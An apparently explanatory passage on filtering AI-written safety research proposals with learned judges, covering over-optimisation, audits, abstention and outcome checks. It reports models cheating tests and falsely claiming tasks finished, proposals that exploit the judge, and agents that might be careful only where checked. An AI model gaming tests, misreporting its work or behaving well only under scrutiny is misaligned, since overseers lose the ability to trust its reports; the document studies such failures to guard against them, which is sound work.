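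In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not be corrected this way, because the first sign of an error could be a dangerous system already in use. Their paper includes no experiments of its own, but it cites developers' findings that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. The researchers concede that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

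### Replies to the argument

Some researchers expect reviewers to do better than this, because checking work is often easier than producing it. A reader can recognise a good experiment without being able to invent it. Sceptics reply that far more documents look convincing than are correct, so an AI system searching for a convincing one will usually find one that is wrong. But a capable system does not pick documents at random, and the sceptics do not account for how good the reviewer is.

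A writer can fool a reviewer who spends five minutes on a 250-word proposal, but it is much harder to fool a specialist who spends a week on it with help from critics looking for faults. If the review is thorough enough, doing good work becomes the easier way to pass. However, learned judges are mostly trained on quick reviews, because experts can provide these in large numbers.

Rejecting a good proposal also matters less in filtering than in other kinds of decision, because an AI system can always write more. The filter in the worked example at the start passed 180 of the 200 sound proposals and 80 of the 800 unsound ones. A stricter filter might pass only 30% of the sound ones and 1% of the unsound ones. Given 3,000 proposals with the same mix, it would also pass 180 sound ones, but only 24 unsound ones.

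Accepting only the highest-scoring proposals works well if those are the most likely to be sound, but fails if they are the ones that exploit the judge. In the example of the persuasive mistake, one of the 1,000 proposals contained the mistake and scored highest. It makes up 0.5% of the top 200 and 10% of the top ten, and a developer who accepts only the top proposal accepts that one. Strictness also cannot make up for a judge that rejects a whole kind of research. If the judge rejects every theoretical proposal, writing three times as many proposals will not get a theoretical one accepted.

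The essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* proposes instead to train agents in good habits of enquiry. Graders would score how well an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies what is uncertain, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. The hope is that an agent with good habits would reach better conclusions than its graders could.

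The essay suggests testing this by keeping recent research out of the training data and checking whether agents can rediscover its main results. This would measure real outcomes, unlike a vote by other language models. The essay also says the method would fail if the agents were seriously misaligned from the start, for example if they cared mainly about getting high scores.

Commenters on the essay objected that an agent might recognise which work people know how to check. It could then be careful on the test questions and careless, or worse, on original research. Others pointed out that the worrying kind of bad research is subtly wrong, not obviously poor. The author replied that agents trained to look for such faults should find at least those that humans would. That is a reasonable defence of using agents as assistants, but it does not cover the faults humans would miss, which are the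 ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### What each safeguard would detect

Having experts label the generator's latest proposals is the most direct protection against over-optimisation, because it reveals proposals that the judge rates highly and the experts do not. If 5% of the latest proposals contain a trick that experts can recognise, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 1% do, the sample will miss the trick more than a third of the time, so it makes sense to label extra proposals from among the highest-scoring ones, where a trick is most likely to be.

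The experts should not see the judge's scores, and some of their reviews should stay out of training. Ye and Benton used expert reviews to check for over-optimisation and also added them to the pool for updating the judge. This reduces the number of reviews needed, but a developer also needs some reviews that have influenced neither the judge nor the decision to stop.

A random audit can reveal mistakes that the experts share with the judge if the auditors spend much longer on each proposal or know something the original experts did not. Fresh labels of the usual kind will not reveal these mistakes. If auditors examine 60 randomly chosen accepted proposals in depth and find all of them sound, it is unlikely that more than about 5% of accepted proposals have flaws the auditors would recognise.

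An audit of rejected proposals can show which sound proposals the filter is losing. It should record what kind of research each one was, as well as how many there were. If the filter rejects ten sound proposals on different subjects, that suggests it is too strict, and generating more proposals can make up for the loss. If all ten are on the same subject, the judge may have learned to give that subject low scores.

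Auditors can also estimate how many errors they miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI system to plant errors in research papers while another team tries to find them. Suppose the second team finds 12 of 20 planted errors, along with 30 real ones. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the team found about 60% of them too, so there were about 50 real errors and 20 remain. Since errors that remain after training may be harder to spot than planted ones, 20 is probably too low.

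A judge abstains by passing a proposal to an expert instead of judging it. The simplest rule is to abstain when a proposal is unlike anything in the training data or has an unusually extreme score. This rule would have caught BABEL's essays, which used rarer words than any real student did. A developer can also have several judges score each proposal and send it to an expert when the scores disagree.

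Abstention does not help when a judge is confident and wrong, and judges trained on the same labels may make the same mistakes. Ye and Benton combined three scoring guides, and over-optimisation still occurred. Abstention can also distort training. If proposals sent to experts earn no reward, the generator learns to avoid anything unfamiliar, including good new ideas, but if they earn a generous reward, it learns to write proposals that the judge is unsure about.

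Outcome checks can detect mistakes that everyone has made, including the auditors. If researchers carry out a random sample of both accepted and rejected proposals, they can learn whether those the judge accepted work better. Including rejected proposals avoids the selective labels problem. Carrying out proposals is expensive, but pilot experiments like those Foster and colleagues used could let researchers test more of them.

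An outcome check is only as good as its measure of success, as the easy thresholds in Kanke's study showed. Researchers should set the test before they see the results, and the generator should not choose it. Training the generator on the result would reward it for exploiting any flaws in the measure, just as training on a judge's score rewards it for exploiting the judge's flaws.

For the hardest questions in safety research, the outcome may arrive too late to be useful. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on finished projects whose outcomes are known but which the agents could not have read about during training. A judge that chose badly among those past proposals would be a poor choice for new ones, and even a good record would justify more trust mainly on questions like those that past research was able to settle.
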